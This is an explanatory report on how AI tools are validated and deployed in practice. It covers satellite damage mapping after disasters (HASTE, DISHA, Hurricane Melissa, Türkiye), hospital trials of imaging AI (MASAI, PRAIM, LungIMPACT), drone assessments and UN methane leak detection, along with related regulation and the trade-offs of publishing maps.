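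The UN General Assembly adopted principles on remote sensing in 1986. They allow states to photograph a country from orbit without its consent, but give that country a claim to the resulting data on reasonable terms. Under the principles, states with data useful to a country struck by a natural disaster should share it as promptly as possible. The principles are not binding, and they predate concerns about the accuracy of AI.

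The EU's AI Act may matter more. Its list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes setting priorities for sending out emergency services, which could cover a map that a fire service uses to decide which streets to search first. The list also includes deciding on behalf of public authorities who is eligible for essential assistance, which could cover a map that a government uses to hand out repair grants. The obligations for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. The developer could argue that the map only prepares a decision made by people, which can be grounds for an exemption, but nobody has yet tested this argument for damage maps. Even if the Act applied, the developer would assess its own compliance. The Act would not normally cover a map made and used outside the EU.

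Documentation is therefore largely voluntary. ISO 19115, a long-standing standard for documenting geographic data, has fields for the area covered and the data's date, origin and quality. It was designed for geographic data in general, so a damage map also needs the model-card rows on training labels and test results. Even for xBD, gaps in the documentation make test scores hard to interpret.

An agency can prepare most of the card before a disaster, as with the hazard log, and leave the analyst to add the image date, the number of labels and the results. If the first map has to go out before anyone has checked it, the card should state that the accuracy is unknown and give a time for the next version.

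### How much of a map to publish

Publishing a detailed damage map lets local people and outside researchers find its errors, and lets journalists compare it with official claims. In a war, an attacker could use the same map to find buildings that are still standing. After a flood, looters could use it to find streets that are probably empty.

The agency can decide separately whether to release each item. The model card and the estimated totals by district reveal almost nothing about individual buildings, so there is rarely a good reason to withhold them. The building-by-building map is sensitive, so the agency could first share it only with rescue organisations that agree to protect it. It could do this immediately, and publish the map later or not at all.

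Coarser public maps can still reveal the state of individual homes. A cell of 100 by 100 metres may contain dozens of homes in a dense city but only one in the countryside. Requiring each published cell to contain at least, say, 20 buildings would prevent this, but it would make rural cells very large.

The benefit of keeping the map secret depends on who might misuse it. An army with its own satellites and analysts would learn little from it, but an armed group without them might learn a lot. The case for early publication is much stronger after an earthquake in a country at peace, because neighbours and local officials can quickly correct mistakes. Families applying for repair grants also need to see their own home's classification so they can appeal it. The agency can let them look up a single address without publishing the whole map.

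## Trials and trial runs in hospitals

A hospital that buys a cleared imaging product still has to find out how it performs on local scanners and whether patients do better with it. It can first run the system in shadow mode, on live cases but with the output hidden from the clinicians making decisions. Then a few clinicians use it on real patients, with the existing safeguards still in place. If the stakes justify it, the hospital then runs a randomised trial, assigning scans at random to be read with or without the AI.

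| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Accuracy on stored scans | Whether the system works with today's scans and computers |
| Shadow mode | Accuracy, breakdowns and the number of flags on live cases | What staff do with the output |
| Limited live use | Whether staff can use the system, how often they overrule it, and obvious harm | Whether patients do better, because there are few of them and no fair comparison |
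| Randomised trial | The effect on care or health where the trial took place | The effect of a later version or in a different health system |

### Shadow mode

*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. In development it had an AUC of 0.90. When it was run on live patients in shadow mode, without affecting their care, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

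Shadow mode also shows how much work a system would create. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in roughly the first two weeks at two London screening services, Google's mammography system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers changed the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. In live use, the original threshold would have sent many extra cases to the panels that settle disagreements between readers.

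The London run included 9,266 women, but screening found only 73 cancers, so a sensitivity of 80% could be measured only to within about 9 percentage points. Even in a longer run, nobody would call back a woman flagged only by the hidden AI, so an apparent false alarm could be an early cancer that is not found until years later.

Hospitals have little guidance on running this stage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers conduct such trials. A hospital should at least decide beforehand how long the run will last and what result would stop the project. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also recommends testing the system on deliberately difficult images,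 such as scans severely distorted by metal implants, before live use. The results can go straight into the hospital's safety case, as they did in an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

The next stage is limited live use. For example, a department might let three radiologists use the tool on weekdays while a colleague still reads every scan without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a heart-medicine paper that sets out a similar sequence, recommends using this stage to study how easy the tool is to use, how often clinicians overrule it, whether they rely on it too much and what else changes in their work.

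### MASAI: one reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, appears to have been the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis, describes the method. The hospital's image archive assigned each examination automatically after the radiographer took the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. Of the first 80,160 women, 127 opted out.

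In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after first looking at the images without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. The table shows the results for the first 39,996 women in this group, leaving out 306 whose examinations the system could not score.

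| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found. But some women with lower scores may have had cancers that a second radiologist would have noticed, so the researchers needed an outcome that included missed cancers.

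The chosen outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly, and they generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Counting the cancers found at screening can mislead, because the count also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Deaths from breast cancer would be an even better outcome, but measuring a difference would take many more years.

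MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' interval cancer rates had to lie below 1.2. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers chose this margin with the saving in radiologists' time in mind, so it is partly a value judgement, like the ratio of misses to false alarms discussed earlier.

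The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

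| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the plausible difference ranges from 28 more per 100,000 women to 70 fewer, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the researchers reported these figures only descriptively.

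The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs some interpretation, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier may help the woman, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have harmed her.

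In the safety analysis, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, and some never would. Lund University describes the extra cancers in later results as mostly small invasive ones, which is more reassuring. If AI is mainly finding cancers sooner, later screening rounds should find fewer.

The benefit for radiologists is clearer. In the safety analysis, they made 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 versus 83,231). Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 an hour the difference would be about 740 hours.

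All of this comes from one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI product. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers collected no data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the method works equally well for different ethnic groups. The trial covered a single screening round and has no results on deaths. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would be no second reading for the AI to replace.

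### PRAIM: a larger study without random assignment

A German study, PRAIM, was far more varied, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and mammography machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and ordinary double reading found 5.7, with about the same recall rates. Two radiologists could still read every mammogram. The software, made by Vara, labelled some examinations "normal" and raised an alert when a radiologist was about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

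PRAIM was observational, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations labelled "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This switching left more of the suspicious examinations in the group read without AI.

The researchers had to correct for this statistically, giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before the correction, the AI group's recall rate was 16% higher than the other group's (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and afterwards it was 2.5% lower. The result held in several alternative analyses, but the researchers couldn't correct for differences that nobody recorded, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

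PRAIM, which covered a wider range of clinics, supports MASAI's finding that radiologists detect more cancers with AI. It also raises the same worry about needless treatment, because in the corrected results detection of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in detection of invasive cancers could have been due to chance. The 2025 results do not include interval cancers.

### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

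In England, the LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts (hospital organisations). The software reordered the queue on randomly chosen weekdays. Radiologists could see its findings every day, so the trial tested only the effect of reordering.

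| Median time from X-ray | With reordering | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed significantly between the groups, and cancers were at similar stages in both. A saving of 13 hours is about 1% of a 46-day wait. With 558 cancers, the trial could still have missed a modest effect on time to diagnosis, as the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The result for CT scans was more precise and makes a useful improvement there unlikely. Interim results had looked better, as the title of AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* suggests.

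Most of the delay came after the report. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and ideally on the same day. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, Woznitza blames the waits that follow the report, including those for the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. Only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day CT scan. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight to CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although that study included only 49 cancers.

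An accurate tool helps a patient only if clinicians act on its finding in time and earlier treatment changes the outcome. Suppose that radiologists in a region would miss 100 treatable cancers a year. A tool flags 70 of them, radiologists accept 40 of those flags, 25 patients get a CT scan soon enough to matter, and earlier treatment changes the outcome for 10. Raising the tool's sensitivity from 70% to 80% would help about one more patient, while scanning all 40 patients whose flags were accepted in time would help about six more.

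LungIMPACT offers some evidence that patients are also lost at the second step. For 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiology report did not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the report found something abnormal. The AI may have flagged something other than the cancer in some of the 53 patients, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting.

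Treating patients faster doesn't always improve their outcomes. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes an AI tool that shortened the time to treatment for heart patients but did not significantly reduce deaths and serious heart problems over the following year.

### Getting the software installed

Hospitals can also struggle to get a tool running at all. In 2023 NHS England started a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 trusts. Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, and the programme also had difficulties with governance, data collection and staff training (Digital Health, *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*, 2025). Eighteen months after contracting should have finished, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools (Tanner, *A third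 of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools*, 2025).

The London mammography team found more specific obstacles. Eight of the nine screening services they interviewed used paper worksheets, which software can't read, to show which reading step came next. The national screening software could not receive the AI's results automatically. It also required a reason for every recall, which the AI didn't supply.

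Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, is more optimistic. She told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since a hospital mainly has to connect the AI to its existing IT systems. That may be true where those systems are fully digital. Hospitals that still use paper worksheets should include the cost of replacing them when working out whether the AI will save money.

### When is accuracy enough?

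Trials like these are rare. Lunde and colleagues (*PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) found patient-outcome studies for only three (0.2%) of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Of the 34 registered trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The search relied on trial links in the FDA's summaries and on device names in medical papers, so it could easily have missed a university trial like MASAI. The study also didn't separate high-risk devices from low-risk ones.

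Lunde and colleagues propose a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. There is a good case that this is excessive for low-risk tools. Doctors already know how to use a correct organ measurement, for example, and they can often see when the software has outlined the wrong thing. Outcome trials of 2,000 patients for all 1,357 devices would need 2.7 million people. They would also be slow, since MASAI's final results came out nearly five years after the first woman joined, and a supplier may replace its software several times in that period. *AI as an intervention* suggests a less demanding source of evidence, a silent trial that measures an outcome closely related to the one that matters.

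It is hard to tell in advance which tools are low-risk. An earlier generation of mammography software only marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check, but Lång and colleagues recount that it increased false alarms and costs, and that its use in screening ultimately could not be justified. Reordering a queue also looks harmless, but in LungIMPACT it cost money and brought patients no measurable benefit. Report times did improve, so a study that measured only those would have made the software look successful.

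How a hospital tests a tool should therefore depend on how it will use it. Accuracy tests and a period in shadow mode are probably enough if a qualified person checks every output and the value of a correct answer is well established. A randomised trial is justified if the tool replaces a reader or rules patients out without human review, or if the hospital is buying it to speed up diagnosis or improve health. The trial has to be large enough to measure the chosen outcome. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a trial of 2,000 women would produce only three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods.

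Such trials can be much cheaper than drug trials. MASAI's image archive automatically assigned women to the trial groups, and LungIMPACT turned a software setting on for some days and off for others and took its outcomes from routine records. A national programme that can't start everywhere at once could randomise the order in which hospitals get the tool, then compare those that already have it with those still waiting.

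## Satellite maps in live operations

Relief agencies can rarely test a new tool for months before relying on it, as hospitals can by running it in shadow mode. With the HASTE platform, analysts train a model after a disaster, and relief organisations may receive its map within hours. Most evidence about such maps therefore comes from checks that analysts made during a response or researchers made afterwards. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab has mapped 31 events since early 2023 with the platform or its predecessors, according to *HASTE*.

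### How an analyst makes a map with HASTE

HASTE first joins the post-disaster images into one scene and loads building footprints from open datasets. The analyst then chooses between two methods. The slower one, which the lab used in Jamaica, works like this:

1. The analyst outlines some examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings on the image.
2. HASTE converts the outlines into labelled pixels. It also labels a strip a few metres wide around each building as background, so that the model learns where buildings end.
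3. It trains a small neural network (a U-Net) on these pixels and uses it to give every pixel in the scene a class.
4. It lays the footprints over the result and calculates what fraction of each building is damaged.
5. The analyst reviews the map, adds labels where it looks wrong and trains again. Each round takes one to two hours.

For a building *b*, the damage fraction in step 4 is

*d*(*b*) = (pixels in *b* that the model classes as damaged) / (valid pixels in *b*).

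A house measuring 10 by 10 metres covers 400 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels. If the model classes 300 of them as damaged, the damaged fraction is 0.75. The agency has to choose the fraction above which a building counts as damaged.

Walls often fall outwards, and footprints may not line up with the new image, so HASTE repeats the calculation with each footprint widened by 10 and by 20 metres. Widening can also lower the damaged fraction by adding undamaged ground. A 10-metre strip enlarges the same house's footprint from 100 to about 814 square metres. If the house collapses completely but all the rubble stays within the original footprint, the damaged fraction falls from 100% to about 12%.

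An analyst who can see that a whole neighbourhood is undamaged can circle it roughly instead of labelling its buildings one by one. Training then adds a penalty equal to the model's average predicted probability of damage for the pixels inside the circle. This is a way to reduce false alarms that takes little labelling work, but if the circle contains a few damaged houses, it also trains the model to miss them.

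The faster method skips the U-Net. As in the xBD experiment described earlier, a pretrained model turns each footprint into a list of numbers, *x*, and the analyst clicks on some buildings to label them. A logistic regression running in the web browser then gives every building a probability of damage:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *c*)).

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *c* that best fit the labels. It can start with three labelled buildings, and it updates the scores within seconds of each click. This method can't detect damage outside the footprints, so it would miss damage in a new settlement that is not yet on the building map.

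The default pretrained model, MOSAIKS, is fast and needs little computation, but in the lab's experiment on xBD it had an AUC of 0.70 with 1% of the labels, compared with 0.82 for DINOv2, which HASTE also offers. An analyst who can spare the computing time should probably switch to DINOv2. The lab has not yet published a matching experiment for the slower method, so most of the evidence about it comes from live responses.

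### Why it retrains each time

Both methods start afresh for each disaster, and the slower one does so for each scene. The aim is a model that fits one image very well, even if it is useless on any other. The model only has to tell damaged roofs from intact ones in one town, in one light and from one angle, which is much easier than recognising damage anywhere in the world.

The drawbacks are that the map can't be produced until the labels are ready, and that an analyst's mistakes spread across the whole scene. If the analyst labels blue tarpaulins as intact roofs, the model will probably mark every house with a tarpaulin as undamaged. Nobody can know in advance how accurate the model will be either, so each map needs the validation report described earlier, for which the analyst labels a separate sample of buildings by eye. The report estimates the total damage and gives the map's precision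 and recall.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The lab mapped four areas covering about 2,300 square kilometres. It used satellite images for Black River and Montego Bay, and aerial photographs for the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the recall and precision.

| | Black River | Montego Bay | St. Elizabeth |
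|---|---|---|---|
| Footprints under cloud | 65,000 of 110,000 | 17,000 of 61,000 | not given |
| Recall | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| Precision | 82% | 71% | 91% |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 31,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| 95% interval | 26,000–37,000 | 15,000–20,000 | not given |
| Misses per 100 damaged buildings | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| False alarms per 100 damaged buildings | 21 | 35 | 8 |

Cloud was a bigger problem in Black River than the model's errors. It hid 59% of the building footprints, so the 96% recall applies only to the other 41%, which the satellite could see. The lab gave cloud its own class and marked the hidden buildings "unknown" in the released files so that they wouldn't be mistaken for undamaged ones. Coordinators still needed another way to check those buildings for damage.

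The three maps suit different jobs. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be during a search for survivors, errors in the St. Elizabeth map cause nearly five times as much harm per damaged building as errors in the Black River map. The St. Elizabeth map is more attractive for distributing repair money because of its high precision. An agency that wanted fewer misses in St. Elizabeth could have tried lowering the damage fraction at which a building counts as damaged.

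The estimated totals leave out buildings of 50 square metres or less, which probably include many of the poorest homes. The town of Black River is in St. Elizabeth, so adding their estimates together could count some buildings twice.

The Black River figure also seems to include some buildings hidden by cloud. *HASTE* gives the 31,000 damaged buildings as 62% of those large enough to assess, which implies about 50,000 such buildings, but only 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud. The estimate therefore seems to be based on the assumption that damage under the cloud was similar to damage elsewhere. The interval of 26,000 to 37,000 would not cover an error in that assumption.

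The precision figures come from places where about half or more of the buildings were damaged. In both Black River and Montego Bay, the published figures imply that the map flagged about a third of the intact buildings as damaged. With the same error rates in an area where 10% of buildings were damaged, the Black River model's precision would fall from 82% to about 24%.

Error rates vary between events, which is a good reason to validate each new map instead of quoting the last one's results. After the earthquakes on the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, the lab mapped about 72,000 buildings and flagged 12% of those free of cloud, so the model can't have been flagging a third of the intact ones. Where images from different satellites overlapped, the lab also recorded which buildings had conflicting results across the separate maps, so that a reviewer could start with those.

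### Mapping the same city twice

After Cyclone Gezani, the lab mapped the city of Toamasina in Madagascar from images taken on 15 February 2026, then mapped part of it again from images taken on 29 March. The first map had 97% recall and 79% precision, and the second had 83% recall and 87% precision. The estimated share of damaged buildings fell from 55% to 43%, although the second map covered less than half the area. Many buildings that both maps covered changed from damaged to undamaged.

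Some of this was probably repair work, but a change in the model's errors can look the same. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 buildings were damaged on both dates. With the error rates above, the first map would flag about 614 buildings and the second about 477, so 137 buildings would appear to have been repaired when none had been. *HASTE* therefore treats the comparison as only suggestive. An agency tracking recovery could have people compare the two images for a random sample of buildings to estimate how many had really changed.

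### The UN's map of the same storm

In late 2025 UNOSAT, the UN mapping service, began using a system called DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action) in live operations. UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads the project, reports that DISHA covered 3,776 square kilometres after Hurricane Melissa and gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings.

DISHA combines a ready-made model with retraining. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for the organisations that built it, describe the steps in the first version. One Google model outlines the buildings, and a second, not trained on the new disaster, uses the post-disaster image to produce a rough heatmap of damage. Analysts use the heatmap to decide where to look. They then label a sample of buildings by comparing images from before and after the disaster, and train a third model, SKAI, on those labels.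 SKAI classifies the remaining buildings, and an analyst corrects its output before UNOSAT releases the map.

SKAI works best with at least 500 examples of each class, which are hard to collect where only 200 buildings are damaged. In tests on nine past disasters, its accuracy was 0.75 or higher when the sample was large and balanced. The full system let analysts cover seven times the area and produce first findings six times faster, in less than a day. The newer version can produce a first damage assessment without retraining.

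For Melissa, UN Global Pulse compared the AI's output with analysts' manual damage assessments and reports "similarity scores" (r²) of 0.84 to 0.94. The score for St. Elizabeth was 0.91, but it measures something different from HASTE's 91% precision in the same parish.

UN Global Pulse describes r² as a correlation between the two maps' densities of damage, and a correlation does not require the totals to match. Suppose that analysts mark 100, 300 and 500 damaged buildings in three districts, and the model marks 50, 150 and 250. The squared correlation is exactly 1, although the model has found at most half of the damage. (Some people use "r²" for a different statistic that would penalise this undercount.)

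Even if every district total matches, the model's map and the analysts' map may disagree about individual buildings. In a district where both mark 300 buildings, they might have only 100 in common. The model's precision and recall against the analysts' map would then both be 33%, though a comparison by district would show no difference.

The UNOSAT and Copernicus analysts also worked from satellite images, so if they and the model both missed damage hidden from above, that counted as agreement. UNOSAT's analysts also normally label SKAI's training examples, so the model may have learned their labeling habits as well as the signs of damage. A building-by-building comparison with a field survey would have tested for all of these problems.

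UN Global Pulse considers scores above 0.8 good enough for operational use. That threshold is reasonable for deciding which districts need help first, because only the pattern of damage matters. The UN Development Programme also used the maps to estimate that Melissa had left 4.8 million tonnes of debris, about 480,000 truckloads. The analysis took days instead of weeks, and Jamaica's prime minister cited it in Parliament. But a tonnage estimate requires accurate totals, and a high correlation doesn't show that the totals are accurate. The model also mainly detects severe damage, a limitation that probably matters less for estimating debris than it would for listing families with leaking roofs.

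### What happened when people checked on the ground

*Turkey Earthquake Report* (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), produced with the national disaster agency, estimated that the February 2023 earthquakes damaged or destroyed 3,849 buildings in four Turkish cities. It used images taken in the first three days after the earthquakes. Two years later, outside researchers tested how well its damage map identified damaged health facilities.

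Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, placed 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies on Microsoft's map and on a similar one from Google. They counted a facility as damaged on Microsoft's map if more than 40% of its footprint was. For the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, they could compare the maps with another source:

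| | Microsoft's map | Google's map |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43% (10–82%) | 43% (10–82%) |
| Specificity | 94% (79–99%) | 97% (83–100%) |

Each map found three of the seven damaged facilities among the 38 assessed. Because only seven were damaged, the intervals for sensitivity are very wide, and the result is weak evidence about how many damaged buildings the maps miss in general. It still shows that a clinic's absence from the list of damaged buildings did not prove that it was standing.

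*HASTE* says that the researchers validated the map against ground truth, but only the dialysis centres had data from the ground. For the hospitals, two people judged the damage from satellite images. Microsoft's map found all three hospitals that looked damaged from above and none of the four dialysis centres with confirmed damage. The type of reference data may matter here, because we would expect this result if the map detects damage visible from above and misses the rest. The result could also be because hospitals are large and stand apart from other buildings, and seven cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

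The maps often differed. Across all 492 facilities, Microsoft's flagged 51 and Google's flagged 21, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair (a kappa of 0.32). These figures imply that the two maps had only 13 flagged facilities in common. At least one map must have been wrong about each of the 46 facilities that only one of them flagged.

Ramachandran and colleagues then tried a coarser method. They divided the cities into cells of 0.125 square kilometres, calculated the share of damaged buildings in each, and counted every facility in the worst quarter of cells as probably damaged. For Microsoft's map, sensitivity rose to 71%, specificity fell to 87%, and the kappa between the two maps rose slightly to 0.38. Microsoft's map now identified five of the seven damaged facilities instead of three, but produced four false alarms instead of two.

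Part of the gain came from flagging more facilities, about 23% of them compared with 10% for the original. A flag also means only that a clinic is in a badly hit area. That is useful for deciding which clinics to telephone first, but a coordinator should not use it to redirect patients.

The researchers examined images of 50 facilities and found that footprints caused many of the errors. In 13 cases, Microsoft's footprints had merged several small buildings into one. If five equal shops share a footprint and one collapses, the damage fraction is 20%, well under the 40% cut-off, so the map shows no damage. At least one of the maps also missed six buildings that appeared completely destroyed. In Microsoft's case, this may be partly because it did not count rubble outside a footprint as damage to the building. Better footprints might therefore help as much as a better model, at least in dense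 city centres.

The most encouraging result comes from Rolling Fork, a Mississippi town that a tornado struck in March 2023. The lab trained a model for that event with the American Red Cross. Against a field survey, the model had a precision of 86% and a recall of 80%, meaning it missed one damaged building in five. These figures are better evidence than the higher recall in Black River because they compare individual buildings with what surveyors found on the ground. Each scene took less than two hours.

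Rolling Fork and the Turkish cities may differ less than they seem, since the interval for Microsoft's sensitivity in Türkiye includes 80%. A real difference is also plausible, because tornadoes tear off roofs, which a satellite can see, while an earthquake can crush a lower floor and leave the roof whole. Fire damage is probably even easier to detect. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, images arrived at 9 am and the lab delivered a map by 1 pm. The map had 99% recall and 96% precision when checked against a reading of the images.

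### Drones

Drones fly below the clouds and take much sharper pictures than satellites, with pixels of 2 to 5 centimetres. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe was the first use of AI on drone images in a real disaster response, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida in 2024. The model assessed 415 buildings in 18 minutes. On disasters outside its training data, it had an average F1 of 0.554 across five damage classes, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The researchers inspected all its output before passing it on, which seems necessary at that level of accuracy.

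The 18 minutes mattered little because getting the images from the field to the model took about a day. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the same deployment, attributes the delay to poor wireless connections. To save time, one field team sent a shrunken image, and the model's labels for 82.6% of the buildings in it turned out to differ from its labels for the full-size version. The researchers had already judged the output from the shrunken image invalid and withheld it. In the same place, correcting misaligned building footprints changed 39.1% of the labels.

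The people receiving the results cared more about the format than about accuracy. When the researchers trained 91 disaster workers to use the system, only one question was about how well the model performed. Emergency managers in Florida had asked for plain lists with street addresses, because few of them had the software or expertise to open a map file. The lack of interest in accuracy is a little worrying, but a readable list is more useful in an emergency than a better map people can't open.

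### Methane alerts

Disaster mappers have only hours to check their work and may never learn what they missed. The UN's Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) detects large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, mostly from oil and gas sites. Its analysts have more time, and they can check the same site again in later images for leaks they missed.

*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes methane detection with EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. EMIT measures light in many narrow bands, and a standard calculation called a matched filter checks each pixel for the pattern that methane leaves. Roads, solar panels and desert dunes can produce a similar pattern, so a neural network uses both the filter's output and an ordinary colour image to mark what appear to be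 plumes. The working version averages the output of five networks that differ only in their random starting points and training runs, so false alarms that only one or two of them produce tend to disappear.

The researchers tested this on 200 full scenes, each about 75 kilometres across, with 311 known plumes:

| Method | Plumes found | Plumes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched filter with a fixed threshold | 225 | 86 | 79,273 |
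| One network (average of five runs) | 213 | 98 | 3,565 |
| Five networks combined | 207 | 104 | 1,501 |

The combined networks found 67% of the plumes, and only 12% of their detections were correct. That precision is tolerable here because nobody outside the team sees the raw detections, though it would make a damage map close to useless. At least two analysts verify each plume, and a third has to confirm it before the UN notifies anyone. The analysts compare the plume's shape with the wind direction, look for a pipeline or well at its source, and check images from other dates, because a plume-shaped patch that appears in all of them is probably a feature of the ground.

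In its first eleven months, the system processed 25,024 scenes. Analysts verified 2,851 leaks, and the UN sent 834 notifications. If false alarms were as common as in the test, analysts also dismissed nearly 190,000 false alarms. The real number may be quite different, because just over half of the test scenes were chosen because they contained plumes.

Studies of other detectors report far fewer false alarms. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) counts 1,158 unconfirmed detections in 20,000 EMIT scenes where NASA expected few plumes, or less than 0.1 per scene, compared with 7.5 in the UN system's test. The two figures are hard to compare because the scenes were of different kinds and the newer study first set aside 355 detections that were probably real leaks. Raising a detector's threshold can also reduce false alarms, but it makes the detector miss more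 plumes.

The number of missed leaks is less certain. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI-assisted work identified 80–85% of confirmed detections before experts reviewed them. This is higher than the 67% in the test, but it excludes leaks that both the AI and the analysts missed. Růžička and colleagues also split their EMIT data by date rather than place, so the same leaking site could appear in both training and test images. The test therefore shows how well the system monitors regions it already covers, and the system may do worse in new ones.

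### Who answers the alerts

Most satellite alerts about methane leaks get no response. OGN News reported in October 2025 that the response rate had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. By July 2026 it was 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), and only ten countries had reached the UN's target of 80%.

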